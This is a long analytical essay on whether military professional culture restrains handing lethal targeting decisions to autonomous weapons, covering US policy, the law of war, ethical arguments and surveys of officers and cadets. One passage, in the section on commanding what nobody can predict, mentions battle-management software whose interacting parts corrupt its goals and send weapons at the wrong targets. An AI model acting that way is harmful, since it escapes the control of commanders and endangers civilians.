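# Military professional culture as a brake on delegating lethal decisions to machines

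## What is military professional culture, and what counts as handing a lethal decision to a machine?

Military professional culture is the set of expectations officers share about what they owe the state, how they treat prisoners and civilians, and who among them may order a killing. Officers learn these expectations in academies and units, and enforce them on one another through reputation and promotion as well as rules. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such weapons have existed in limited forms since at least the early 1990s, and progress in computer vision has widened the range of targets they can find and hit. Governments have discussed restricting them at the United Nations since 2014. Some people expect officers to keep machines from making the choice to kill more dependably than a treaty would, because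 officers regard that choice as their own.

Most of the evidence on this expectation comes from the United States, which has had a written policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. Its Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since an executive order of September 2025, according to the *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff. Recent documents therefore use the title Secretary of War where older ones use Secretary of Defense.

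### Officers as a profession

The usual starting point is *The Soldier and the State* (1957), in which the political scientist Samuel Huntington classed officers as professionals, like doctors, lawyers and clergy, on three grounds. Officers have expertise in what Huntington called the management of violence, which means planning and directing organized force, as distinct from fighting in person. They have responsibility, because they use that skill on behalf of society and not for whoever pays. And they have corporateness, a sense of being a body distinct from lay people, with its own say over who enters, who is promoted and what counts as misconduct. Huntington had only officers in mind, but armed forces now tend to extend the word "profession" to enlisted personnel, which matters here because enlisted crews operate many of the weapons in question.

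All three traits bear on delegating lethal decisions to machines. If officers' expertise is judgment about force, software that exercises that judgment takes over the core of their job. Responsibility gives officers a reason to want an identifiable person behind each strike, and corporateness gives them the means to punish colleagues who carry out strikes without one.

Part of Huntington's theory could also weaken this brake. *Democracy at Arms*, from the Ashbrook Center, describes the theory as a bargain in which civilians leave operations and tactics to officers, and officers in return stand "ready to carry out the wishes of any civilian group" with legitimate authority over policy and grand strategy. It is not obvious whether letting a drone pick its own target is a matter of tactics or policy. If it is tactics, officers can claim the decision, but if it is policy, under their profession's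 norm of obedience they should comply with what civilians decide. The sociologist Morris Janowitz, author of *The Professional Soldier* (1960), wanted closer ties between the military and society, whereas Huntington wanted distance, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

### Who makes a rule, and who can undo it

People who discuss restraint on autonomous weapons often run together several kinds of rule. The kinds differ most in whose hand can cancel them.

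| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Professional norm: a shared expectation among officers about right conduct | Officers, over years, through teaching, example and promotion | Nobody by signature; it changes as officers' habits and careers change |
| Doctrine: an armed force's official written teaching on how it fights | Senior officers and their staffs | Their successors, in the next edition |
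| Directive: an order from the top of a ministry to everyone in it | In the US, the secretary or deputy secretary of defense | The same officials, or a president who instructs them |
| Law | In the US, Congress, normally with the president's signature | Congress, by passing another law, or a court |
| Treaty | Governments, by negotiating and ratifying | Each government for itself, by withdrawing; a change of text needs other parties' agreement |

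The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, sets American policy on autonomy in weapons. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the directive in 2012, and a successor, Kathleen Hicks, signed the version that took effect in January 2023. It binds only that department, and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it does not cover the CIA, for example. The directive also makes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, responsible for publishing joint doctrine on these weapons in line with its terms.

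In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) showed how easily a directive can be changed. In it, President Trump gave the secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a new review every year. Congress had earlier required the department to notify it within 30 days of any change, but that requirement doesn't let Congress stop one. A statute would be harder to change. A Senate panel approved rules on autonomous weapons in 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but they won't bind anyone until both chambers pass them and they become law.

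A professional norm appeals to those who hope it will hold largely because it has no text that anyone could cancel. Without a text, it is also hard to establish what the norm requires or whether a given officer has broken it.

### The steps of a strike

Soldiers call the sequence of steps that leads to an attack the kill chain. American manuals break it into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Six slightly different steps are more useful for examining who decides: find, identify, select, approve, engage and assess.

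A strike begins when a person or machine finds an object with a drone camera, a radar or an intercepted radio signal. The next steps are to identify the object, for example as a tank or a tractor, and to select it for attack from among those identified. A person with the authority to order the strike must then weigh it against the law and standing orders before approving it. The crew engages the target by launching the weapon and guiding it in, then assesses the damage and considers whether to strike again.

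A machine can take over work at any of these steps, and few people object at most of them. Homing missiles have steered themselves to their targets for generations, and nobody thinks the missile decides to kill. Delegation here means that a machine chooses the target or chooses to strike. The earlier steps also matter, because an officer who approves an attack on a "tank" that software has mislabeled has not approved an attack on what will actually be hit.

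Decision-support systems propose or rank targets and leave the approval to a person. A House of Representatives subcommittee has described the broader category as systems for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. (Weaponeering is the matching of a munition to a target.) How much the person really decides depends on whether they check the recommendation, and people who work with such tools are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so planning software that fires nothing appears to fall outside it.

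### In, on and out of the loop

The Pentagon has three terms for the weapons themselves. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that an operator has selected. It may also find and track potential targets, cue them to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in on the target, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. An autonomous weapon system, as defined at the outset, can engage targets without that selection. An operator-supervised weapon system is an autonomous weapon that its operator can monitor and stop before it does unacceptable damage.

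Academic and public debate uses different terms for roughly the same categories. A person is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of an operator-supervised one, and "out of the loop" of one that runs unsupervised. The directive does not define these phrases, and they are slightly misleading because "on the loop" suggests partial autonomy, while the department classes such a weapon as autonomous.

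These categories don't depend on how sophisticated the machine is. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could detect and destroy enemy radars on its own from the early 1990s, arguably meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The categories also don't determine whether a weapon is allowed. American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service noted in correcting news reports. Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," and it requires an extra review by senior officials for many autonomous weapons. In treaty talks the rival standard is "meaningful human control," which forty-two states backed in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove,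 an Australian Army site for professional education.

### One munition, three modes

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that can circle over an area before diving on a target. Suppose a brigade wants to stop tanks near a road junction and has a loitering munition with a camera, a radio link and software that recognizes armored vehicles.

In the first mode, the operator watches the video as the software marks three vehicles on the screen. The operator picks one and orders the attack, and the munition follows that vehicle down even if jamming cuts the link during the dive. A person selected the target and approved the strike, so the weapon is semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 left more to the crew, who flew it themselves until the final dive.

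Now the crew changes a setting. The software picks a vehicle and starts the attack by itself, while the operator sees the chosen target and has a few seconds to abort. This is called operator-supervised, or "on the loop," use. The attack goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it, and the value of that veto depends on how much time the operator has, how good the picture is, and how many other munitions they are watching.

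In the last mode, the crew has no link to the munition after launch. Beforehand, they enter a map area, a time limit and a target category, such as "tanks." The munition searches the area and dives on whatever fits the category, so the machine selects the individual target. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a munition Russia deployed in February 2025, as working in much this way.

The hardware can be the same for all three, so a label in a brochure tells us little. The American company Anduril marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final call on each target. By Just Security's account, the drones were reportedly run as semi-autonomous weapons, though they were capable of more autonomy. The Department of Defense addresses part of this problem by counting a weapon with both semi-autonomous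 and autonomous modes as autonomous for purposes of senior approval. Commanders also may not later use a weapon in an autonomous way that nobody approved.

The definition is harder to apply to groups of targets. Operators of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a single target or a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as a model of tank. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation its scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The article leaves open whether a person has selected the targets if the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area. By the wording of the definition, a drone that attacks any tank it finds there has switched from pursuing a particular formation to pursuing a class, which would make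 it autonomous even though nobody changed a setting.

### Duties under the law of war

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, places three duties on people who plan and carry out attacks. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce the harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

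These duties apply at different points in the kill chain. Distinction mostly applies when a target is identified and selected. Proportionality applies at approval, and it is a judgment about value as much as about fact, because somebody has to decide how much civilian harm destroying a bridge or a tank would justify. Precaution applies at every step up to impact. In the brigade's first mode, an operator who sees a bus pull up beside the tank can call off the dive. With no link, the commander has to judge proportionality before launch, based on how a road junction may look an hour later.

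Lawyers also review the weapon itself in a separate process. Since 1974, American reviewers have asked whether a new weapon could be used lawfully (Wood and Hamilton, 2026, *Winning by the Rules*). The loitering munition could easily pass such a review, and a crew could still use it unlawfully.

### What a brake would do

An officer corps that dislikes delegating lethal decisions to machines can resist in several ways. A service can refuse to buy an autonomous weapon, or a commander can refuse to use it. Officers can delay the weapon by insisting on another round of tests. They can restrict it to targets such as radars or incoming missiles and rule out people as targets. They can also set conditions on its use, such as an abort button, a time limit or a geographic boundary.

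Armed forces that narrow a weapon's use or attach conditions to it still adopt the weapon. They could therefore restrict delegation considerably and still end up with a great many autonomous weapons, and anyone who counts only refusals will miss most of the norm's effect. But not every restriction comes from the norm. Just Security notes that limits on use often derive from technical shortcomings, such as the risk of hacking or of strikes on unintended targets. An officer who keeps a person in the loop because the software is poor may well remove that person when the software improves.

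The idea that professional culture restrains delegation contains three claims, and each could be false even if the ones before it are true. The first is that the norm exists: officers widely believe that a person should choose whom to kill, and for reasons beyond distrust of unreliable equipment. Surveys and military writing can provide evidence of this. The second is that the norm changes conduct, so that officers buy, approve and fire weapons differently because of it. Evidence for this has to come from procurement and combat, since an officer may tell a researcher one thing and do another at a console with forty targets waiting. The third is that the norm lasts under pressure, when the enemy's machines are faster, the war is going badly or a political superior has given the order. The comparison with treaties depends most on this third claim, because governments can also abandon a treaty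 when keeping it puts them at a disadvantage.

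## Why would soldiers object to machines that decide to kill?

General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second most senior officer in the US armed forces, raised this objection before the Senate Armed Services Committee in July 2017. The transcript, *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of General Paul J. Selva* (2017), records that he expected "a raucous debate" in the Department of Defense about taking people out of the decision to use lethal force. Selva wanted to keep them in and thought it unreasonable to leave robots "in charge of whether or not we take a human life." He said that Americans "take our values to war" and that the law of war demands proportional and discriminate action. He also feared unleashing robots "that we do not know how to control."

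A year earlier, Selva had made the point in terms of blame. In an official news report, Garamone (2016) quoted the general as saying that the military spends a great deal of time on whether its tools "absolve humans of the decision to inflict violence on the enemy," and that it will not let them do so. Selva did not object to violence itself, and told the same audience that the military's job is to defeat the enemy.

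When Senator Gary Peters questioned Selva in 2017, he said the department allowed no machine to take lethal action without a human operator in the loop, and Selva spoke of "keeping that restriction." Directive 3000.09 contains no such ban, so Selva either went along with the senator's mistake or was defending a stricter rule than the written one. Some machines could also already fire without a person choosing each target. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies autonomy at the Center for a New American Security, responded to the testimony in a press note, *Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs Comments on Autonomous Weapons*. Scharre (2017) wrote that more than thirty countries had defenses, such as the Patriot missile system, that could engage incoming threats automatically while people supervised.

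Similar worries appear in work from the military's own schools. Bell (2025), a fellow of the Army War College, compared autonomous weapons with unrestricted submarine warfare, anti-personnel landmines and "signature" drone strikes, which target people whose behavior fits a pattern. Bell found recurring problems: weaker human control, difficulty telling lawful targets from others, and doubt about who was accountable.

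Statements like these draw on four arguments, about responsibility, judgment, honor and control. An officer can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

### Someone has to answer for a killing

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, set out the best-known version of the argument from responsibility. It runs as follows:

1. People can fight a war justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
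2. When an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, the candidates are the people who designed it, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine.
3. None of them can fairly answer for it.
4. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI is working properly and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the pilot is an AI.

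The first premise rests on respect for the enemy. Sparrow writes that if nobody accepts responsibility for killing people, we treat them "like vermin," and that their relatives are owed an account of who decided and why. The premise also has a practical basis, because courts cannot deter war crimes if there is never anyone to prosecute.

The third premise needs more argument. The designers may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience will make choices they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares the designers to parents, whom nobody blames for what their children do after leaving home. The officer who sent the weapon out did not choose the target either. Holding the machine responsible would require being able to punish it, and only something that can suffer can be punished. Sparrow draws a parallel with child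 soldiers, who act on their own and so are not fully under their commanders' control, but who cannot fairly be held responsible for what they do.

Officers have a personal reason to object, because an army that insists on blaming someone for a machine's decision will probably blame the commander, who could go to prison for a choice they didn't make. Sparrow concludes that autonomous weapons are unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

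T. X. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel at the National Defense University, argues in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* (2023) that these weapons create no gap in accountability, because a person still has to program, position, arm and activate them. After a bad strike, investigators would look at whoever launched the weapon and whoever gave the order, as they do now. Scharre (2018) adds that the law of war does not require individual accountability. It places duties on people, and machines are not legal agents. Sparrow's first premise is therefore a moral claim, which an officer could reject without breaking any law.

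Hammes's reply works for most of the weapons that armies have now, and Sparrow partly concedes it. A weapon that occasionally errs resembles long-range artillery, whose commanders accept that a shell may land wide. Sparrow has in mind a machine that acts on reasons of its own. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon is much broader and can include a munition that dives on anything shaped like a tank. But responsibility can weaken well before a machine has reasons of its own. An officer who does not know why the software selected one truck over another can sign for the strike and still be unable to explain it. Keeping a person in the loop does not fully solve this. Sparrow pointed out in 2007 that a fighter pilot who shoots at an icon because a computer has marked it as hostile is relying on a decision the pilot did not make.

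### Reading the scene

Ray Ramos, who led a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues that software should not make the decision to kill in ground combat because it lacks judgment. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Ramos (2026) writes that soldiers in close combat have to infer what people intend. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Someone at an upstairs window may be hanging out laundry or about to shoot. Software compares pixels with patterns it has learned and returns a probability, which Ramos does not count as judgment. Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

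The essay opens with a mistake Ramos made. In August 2009 the platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst and had already taken casualties. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told the company commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own.

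This story is awkward evidence for human judgment, because human judgment failed. Ramos admits that software combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome, and objects only to letting it make the final decision. The story better illustrates responsibility, since a person took responsibility for the error within minutes.

A case Scharre described in a Stanford lecture illustrates the argument from judgment. In Afghanistan, his team saw a little girl scouting their position on behalf of enemy fighters, and they held their fire. Scharre said a robot programmed to comply with the rules of war would have shot at her, according to Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*. He asked how an engineer could build a robot that would recognize when a lawful shot was still wrong.

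One reply, from the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023), is that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealized soldier who sees accurately and reasons well. Soldiers at the end of a twenty-hour firefight may do neither. Another reply is that engineers could write a rule against firing on children. That would settle Scharre's case, but somebody has to think of each such rule in advance. Some philosophers go further and claim that rules cannot capture moral reasoning, and that a machine could never act for the right reasons even if it did the right thing. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later article in the journal that published Sparrow's paper, rejects both their arguments and Sparrow's.

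Better technology could weaken Ramos's examples more than Scharre's. Ramos thinks more data and computing power will not close the gap, but many of those examples would no longer hold if software could tell a broom from a rifle more reliably than a tired squad can.

### Honor and personal risk

Another objection comes from the warrior ethos, which holds that soldiers may kill honorably because they risk death themselves and have to live with their decisions. A machine does neither, so on this view an army that leaves killing to machines keeps the power to kill but gives up part of what made its use honorable. Heller, who rejects the argument, describes it as the claim that a combatant using lethal force must "suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice."

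Moral injury is the lasting distress of people who believe they have done, or failed to stop, something deeply wrong. Army chaplains are preparing for it as AI reaches the battlefield, according to Campbell (2026) in *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield*. Letting a machine decide to kill may not prevent this distress. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article in a Marine Corps University journal, examines how soldiers become morally "enmeshed" with the machines they work beside, which could leave them feeling guilty for acts they did not choose.

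The military profession gave up on equal risk long ago, which weakens the argument from honor. Artillery crews, submariners and bomber pilots have all killed people who had little chance of hitting back, and they kept their place in the profession. Drone pilots run almost no physical risk, but they still suffer emotional distress and mental overload, according to *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026). An officer who accepts drone pilots as soldiers has already dropped the requirement of bodily risk, which leaves only the demand that a person make the decision and live with it afterward.

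Philosophers have tried to base the argument on respect for the victim instead. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, argued that using autonomous weapons denies enemy combatants the respect that even the use of accepted weapons shows them. A reply, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), called that difference illusory. Hammes doubts that being killed by an exhausted, angry or prejudiced human is any more dignified than being killed by a machine. It is hard to see how a soldier shelled from twenty miles away benefits from a person having picked the coordinates.

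### Commanding what nobody can predict

Commanders need to know roughly how a weapon will behave to plan around it and use it responsibly, but software that learns or interacts with other software may do things that nobody expected. Zampaglione and colleagues give the example of battle management software whose parts interact in unforeseen ways, corrupting its goals and sending weapons at the wrong targets. Selva has the same worry about robots that people do not know how to control. This also concerns officers who have no philosophical objection to such machines, because an unpredictable weapon could lose them the battle.

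A Council on Foreign Relations article argues that existing law already covers this objection. The law prohibits an autonomous weapon that behaves unpredictably, and anyone who knowingly uses one that cannot reliably hit only lawful targets commits a war crime. On that reading, the objection rules out unpredictable or unreliable weapons, whether or not they are autonomous.

Commanders also trust many people they cannot predict. *In Search of the 'German Way of Fighting'* (Neder, 2019) describes how German armored forces in the Second World War relied on *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics, which gave front-line commanders the independence to respond as the battle changed. American officers learn a version of the same idea. Much of the distrust of machines is instead a worry about responsibility. A lieutenant has been through the same schools as the colonel, can explain a decision afterward,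 and, unlike a machine, can face a court-martial for it.

Some people inside the institution want to manage the problem by exercising control earlier. In a monograph from the Army War College's press, Deveraux (2026) urges the department to define human judgment across the whole engagement rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. Commanders would then exercise much of their control by deciding beforehand when, where and how to use the weapon. That would satisfy an officer who wants predictable effects, but not Ramos, who wants a person to make the lethal decision itself.

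### Reasons to hand the decision over

Officers also learn values that favor delegation, and these would carry weight even with someone who cared nothing for careers or budgets.

Officers have a duty to protect their own troops and a duty to win. In August 2023, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced a program to field thousands of autonomous systems, one selling point was that the systems put fewer people in the line of fire. Hammes complains that Directive 3000.09 never mentions a moral imperative to use autonomous weapons to protect American troops or improve the odds of success. He finds it hard to imagine a less ethical choice than going to war and sacrificing citizens without giving them the weapons to win.

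For two decades, American drone crews hunted individuals in operations that took days or weeks, while analysts weighed the evidence and senior officers consulted lawyers. Hammes concedes that refusing to use autonomous weapons in those conditions was right and still is, but supports using them when hundreds of drones are in the air at once and the enemy is jamming the radio links. Hammes and Ramos therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, since both would keep a person in the decision when the scene is confusing and there is time to think.

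Obedience is also a professional norm. In Huntington's account, officers carry out the policy of legitimate civilian leaders. An order to field an autonomous weapon is not unlawful merely because the weapon is autonomous, so an officer who objects on grounds of honor would be setting honor against obedience.

The most direct challenge to soldiers who object is the claim that machines could spare civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that a robot without fear, anger or a wish for revenge could follow the law of war better than people do. Arkin's design would check a proposed attack against legal constraints and withhold fire if the attack would violate them. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* applies the idea to the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. It argues that a drone built to Arkin's model would not have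 fired on the hospital by itself and would have warned a human operator that the attack might be a war crime.

Arkin's argument assumes that the drone would have known it was looking at a hospital. The American crew in 2015 thought they were attacking a different building. Either a machine or a crew with the right map would have prevented the disaster. His argument is stronger when applied to deliberate crimes, such as a unit taking revenge for a dead friend, because the soldiers know the facts and fire anyway.

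*Crimes of Dispassion* argues that a lack of emotion does not prevent atrocities. A calm organization can commit far larger ones than an angry soldier can. Colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide have often depended on systematic killing, and autonomous weapons make killing more systematic.

### The Imperial German Army

The German army between 1871 and 1918 had a strong professional culture that did not restrain violence. In *Absolute Destruction* (2004), the historian Isabel Hull argues that the army's routines drove it to seek the complete destruction of its enemies, because no effective civilian institution held it back. Military culture here means ingrained habits of thinking and acting in war, which may differ from the principles officers would state.

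The starkest case came in German South West Africa, now Namibia, where war with the Herero people began in January 1904. *The great General of the Kaiser* recounts that in October the German commander, General Lothar von Trotha, ordered that every Herero man in German territory be shot or expelled. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow pressed the Kaiser to revoke the order, and Berlin did so in December, after many thousands of Herero had died. In 1918 the General Staff planned to keep fighting for victory even if this destroyed Germany.

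British forces also acted brutally in the South African War, but public opinion and eventually the government reined them in. The historian John Horne, in an endorsement of Hull's book, takes this contrast with Germany as support for its argument. But Neder notes that military historians have repeatedly contested the idea of a distinct German path to destruction, and that some have stressed breaks in the tradition and cases of refusal.

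Even if Hull overstates the contrast, the German example weakens the hope that a proud and cohesive officer corps will restrain itself, since officers can be just as cohesive around a norm of annihilating the enemy. It also weakens the hope that leaving lethal decisions to humans rather than machines guarantees mercy, since Trotha was using his own judgment and politicians had to overrule him.

### A machine more accurate than a soldier

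If a weapon misidentified targets less often than a well-trained soldier under the same conditions, the objection from control would lose most of its force. It would keep some because an average error rate reveals little about how a weapon fails. Soldiers mostly make mistakes separately, while ten thousand copies of one program could make the same mistake on the same day, especially if the enemy had discovered what triggers it. But testing and safeguards can reduce that risk, so officers who object only on this ground could be persuaded.

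More accurate machines would answer only part of the objection from judgment. They would resolve Ramos's worry about telling brooms from rifles. They would not have protected the girl in Afghanistan, whom Scharre considered a lawful target, because a machine better at finding lawful targets would have been more likely to fire on her. Officers could still insist that a person decide wherever the law permits a killing that a decent soldier would refuse.

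The objection from honor is that killing should remain a personal act, so it would still hold logically if machines made fewer errors than soldiers. I doubt it would last in practice, though, because officers would have to accept more deaths among their own troops and among civilians to uphold it, and the profession has already given up most of the personal risk that the argument once rested on.

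The objection about responsibility would hold up best if machines became more accurate than soldiers. If a machine wrongly killed one person where soldiers would have killed ten, that person's family would still be entitled to know who decided and why. But accuracy also makes it fairer to hold the commander responsible. A commander who knows how often a weapon errs, and who chooses where and when to release it, is in much the same position as one who orders an artillery barrage. An officer moved only by this objection would accept the weapon if they understood it well enough to answer for what it did, which is much less than Selva asked for in 2017.

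## What do officers say when they are surveyed?

Selva and Ramos volunteered their views, and officers who speak up may not be typical. Surveys of officers, cadets and soldiers in several countries give some idea of how common such objections are, but most of the samples are small. Few of the surveys include a direct question about whether a machine may ever decide to kill. They usually measure trust in a system or willingness to serve beside it, which are not quite the same as moral judgments.

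### Two war colleges, October 2023

The most detailed evidence on American officers is in Paul Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College in October 2023. The US military draws its generals and admirals from the students at these colleges. Most respondents were between 36 and 55.

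Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which each respondent judges a series of invented cases whose features vary randomly and independently, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. He asked the officers to imagine a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against an enemy of similar strength. Nine features varied from case to case: whether the technology worked on the ground, in the air or in space; its purpose; its precision; how autonomous it was; how many civilians it harmed; how many American soldiers it saved; how much it helped the mission; who regulated it; and which other country had it.

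Each officer read nine cases and rated their trust in the technology from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko wrote for the Modern War Institute that the survey received nearly a hundred good responses, which produced more than 800 ratings. The published analysis converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.25 equals one step on the original scale.

| Change in the case | Average effect on trust |
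|---|---|
| Full autonomy instead of control shared between human and machine | −0.09 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Gathering intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |
| Highest instead of lowest number of civilian casualties | −0.31 |
| A different country also using the technology | No significant effect |

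Full autonomy lowered officers' trust slightly, from an average rating of 0.68 when human and machine shared control to 0.59. The lower rating is still above the midpoint of the scale, although many of the cases behind it involved nothing lethal. Officers also trusted technology operated entirely by hand less than shared control, so their trust did not simply rise with the amount of human control.

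Autonomy bothered the officers more when the machine was carrying out strikes, and Lushenko estimated that this combination reduced trust by 0.12. Several officers explained their ratings in terms similar to Selva's, and one wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision." But another was willing to accept accuracy as compensation for the lack of human responsibility, and wanted precision above 95 percent for a strike system "without a human to hold accountable."

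Civilian casualties affected officers' trust far more than anything else. Cases with the most civilian casualties had an average rating of 0.47, slightly on the side of distrust. Some officers described weighing civilian deaths against American lives, and one would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many US soldiers. This moral judgment concerns what the weapon does, so it would apply equally to a bomb that a person aims.

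International regulation also raised the officers' trust, by about as much as full autonomy lowered it. Ratings were almost identical under American regulation (0.66 against 0.67), so the experiment shows more clearly that officers prefer some oversight to none than that they prefer international oversight. Lushenko suggests that outside approval may help shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong, which would ease the unfairness to officers that Sparrow described.

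Officers' trust in the technology did not depend on whether China, Russia, France or Israel also had it. Lushenko had expected officers to trust a system more if an adversary used it too, but some said they felt less confident, and one reasoned that China might have developed countermeasures. Measuring trust may miss the effect of competition, because a rival's drones can give an officer a strong reason to want similar ones without giving any reason to think they will work.

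The surveyed officers read about a technology that army forces used in combat, and the earlier account for the Modern War Institute described the survey as being about partnering with machines on the battlefield. The results are therefore better evidence about trust in AI weapons than about trust in AI advice to generals, although Lushenko presents them as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis.

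### Approving what one does not trust

In the same month, Lushenko ran a separate experiment at the two colleges that asked officers about both their trust in AI-enhanced military technologies and their support for them. He reported it in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). Trust here means believing that a technology will reliably do what is expected of it, and support means approving of its adoption.

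Four groups of officers read about AI that helped with either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. A fifth group, the baseline, read a version that specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight. Compared with the baseline, trust in AI that helped with strategic decisions was 18.8 percent lower under machine oversight and 10.5 percent lower under human oversight. Support for strategic AI under machine oversight was lower by almost as much as trust.

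Of the four arrangements, officers most supported the one in which a machine oversaw tactical decisions, but they supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this arrangement "minotaur warfare," after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body, because the machine directs the people who fight.

Lushenko thinks officers expect such systems to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it, which senior leaders regard as the key to beating a strong enemy. Officers may therefore feel obliged to support a way of fighting that goes against their own preferences. In the Army War College podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, he said more strongly that senior officers have been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust."

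If Lushenko is right, military culture can push officers toward machine autonomy as well as hold them back from it. An officer may doubt a weapon, keep quiet because the leadership has called it decisive, and consider that professional. The experiment measured the gap between trust and support but did not test the reasons for it, so it cannot confirm this motive. "Minotaur warfare" also covers machines that tell soldiers where to go, so an officer who approves of it does not necessarily approve of a weapon that chooses whom to kill.

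In this study, officers who thought that other countries' adoption compelled the United States to follow also tended to trust the technology more. This is a correlation between two attitudes, whereas the conjoint experiment varied who had the technology and found no effect. Officers who are enthusiastic about AI may well worry more about missing out on it. Officers with more education trusted the technology less.

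On the podcast, Lushenko described a survey about drones, open to every chaplain in the US Army, in which chaplains could consider a strike legitimate without supporting it to the same degree. Researchers who ask about only one of these attitudes can easily mistake it for the other.

### Cadets and the next generation

The Modern War Institute article also reports a November 2023 follow-up survey of nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students as officers. The cadets judged the same kinds of cases as the senior officers but trusted the technology more. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentified targets more often, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

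Lushenko and Sparrow, the philosopher behind the argument from responsibility, wrote about cadets in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024). On the podcast, Lushenko concluded from their research that the military can train cadets to trust and support minotaur warfare. Sparrow warned against deferring to young people just because they grew up with computers. They may understand the technology better, or they may be so used to it that they no longer notice what is wrong with it.

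Australian cadets were warier, at least in 2019. *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt 2020) analyzes a survey of more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all aged 18 to 24. The cadets read descriptions of four levels of autonomy and answered whether they would deploy on a combat mission in a team with robots.

When a person controlled every function of the robot, 3.3 percent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling. The figure rose to 6 percent when the robot could carry out some preprogrammed functions by itself. When it could make preprogrammed decisions about using force inside a set area, 51.7 percent were still willing or somewhat willing. In the last scenario, in which the robot would meet common definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon, 13.2 percent were fully willing.

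Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a significant majority would not deploy alongside such a weapon, but their figures for each service show a majority against it only if the undecided count as opponents. In the last scenario, 41.9 percent of navy trainees, 48.2 percent of army trainees and 50 percent of air force trainees were unwilling or somewhat unwilling. About half of the trainees were prepared to serve beside the robot in the third scenario. Galliott and Wyatt class that robot as semi-autonomous, but it applies its own criteria to decide on force within an area, so it would arguably be autonomous by the Pentagon's definition.

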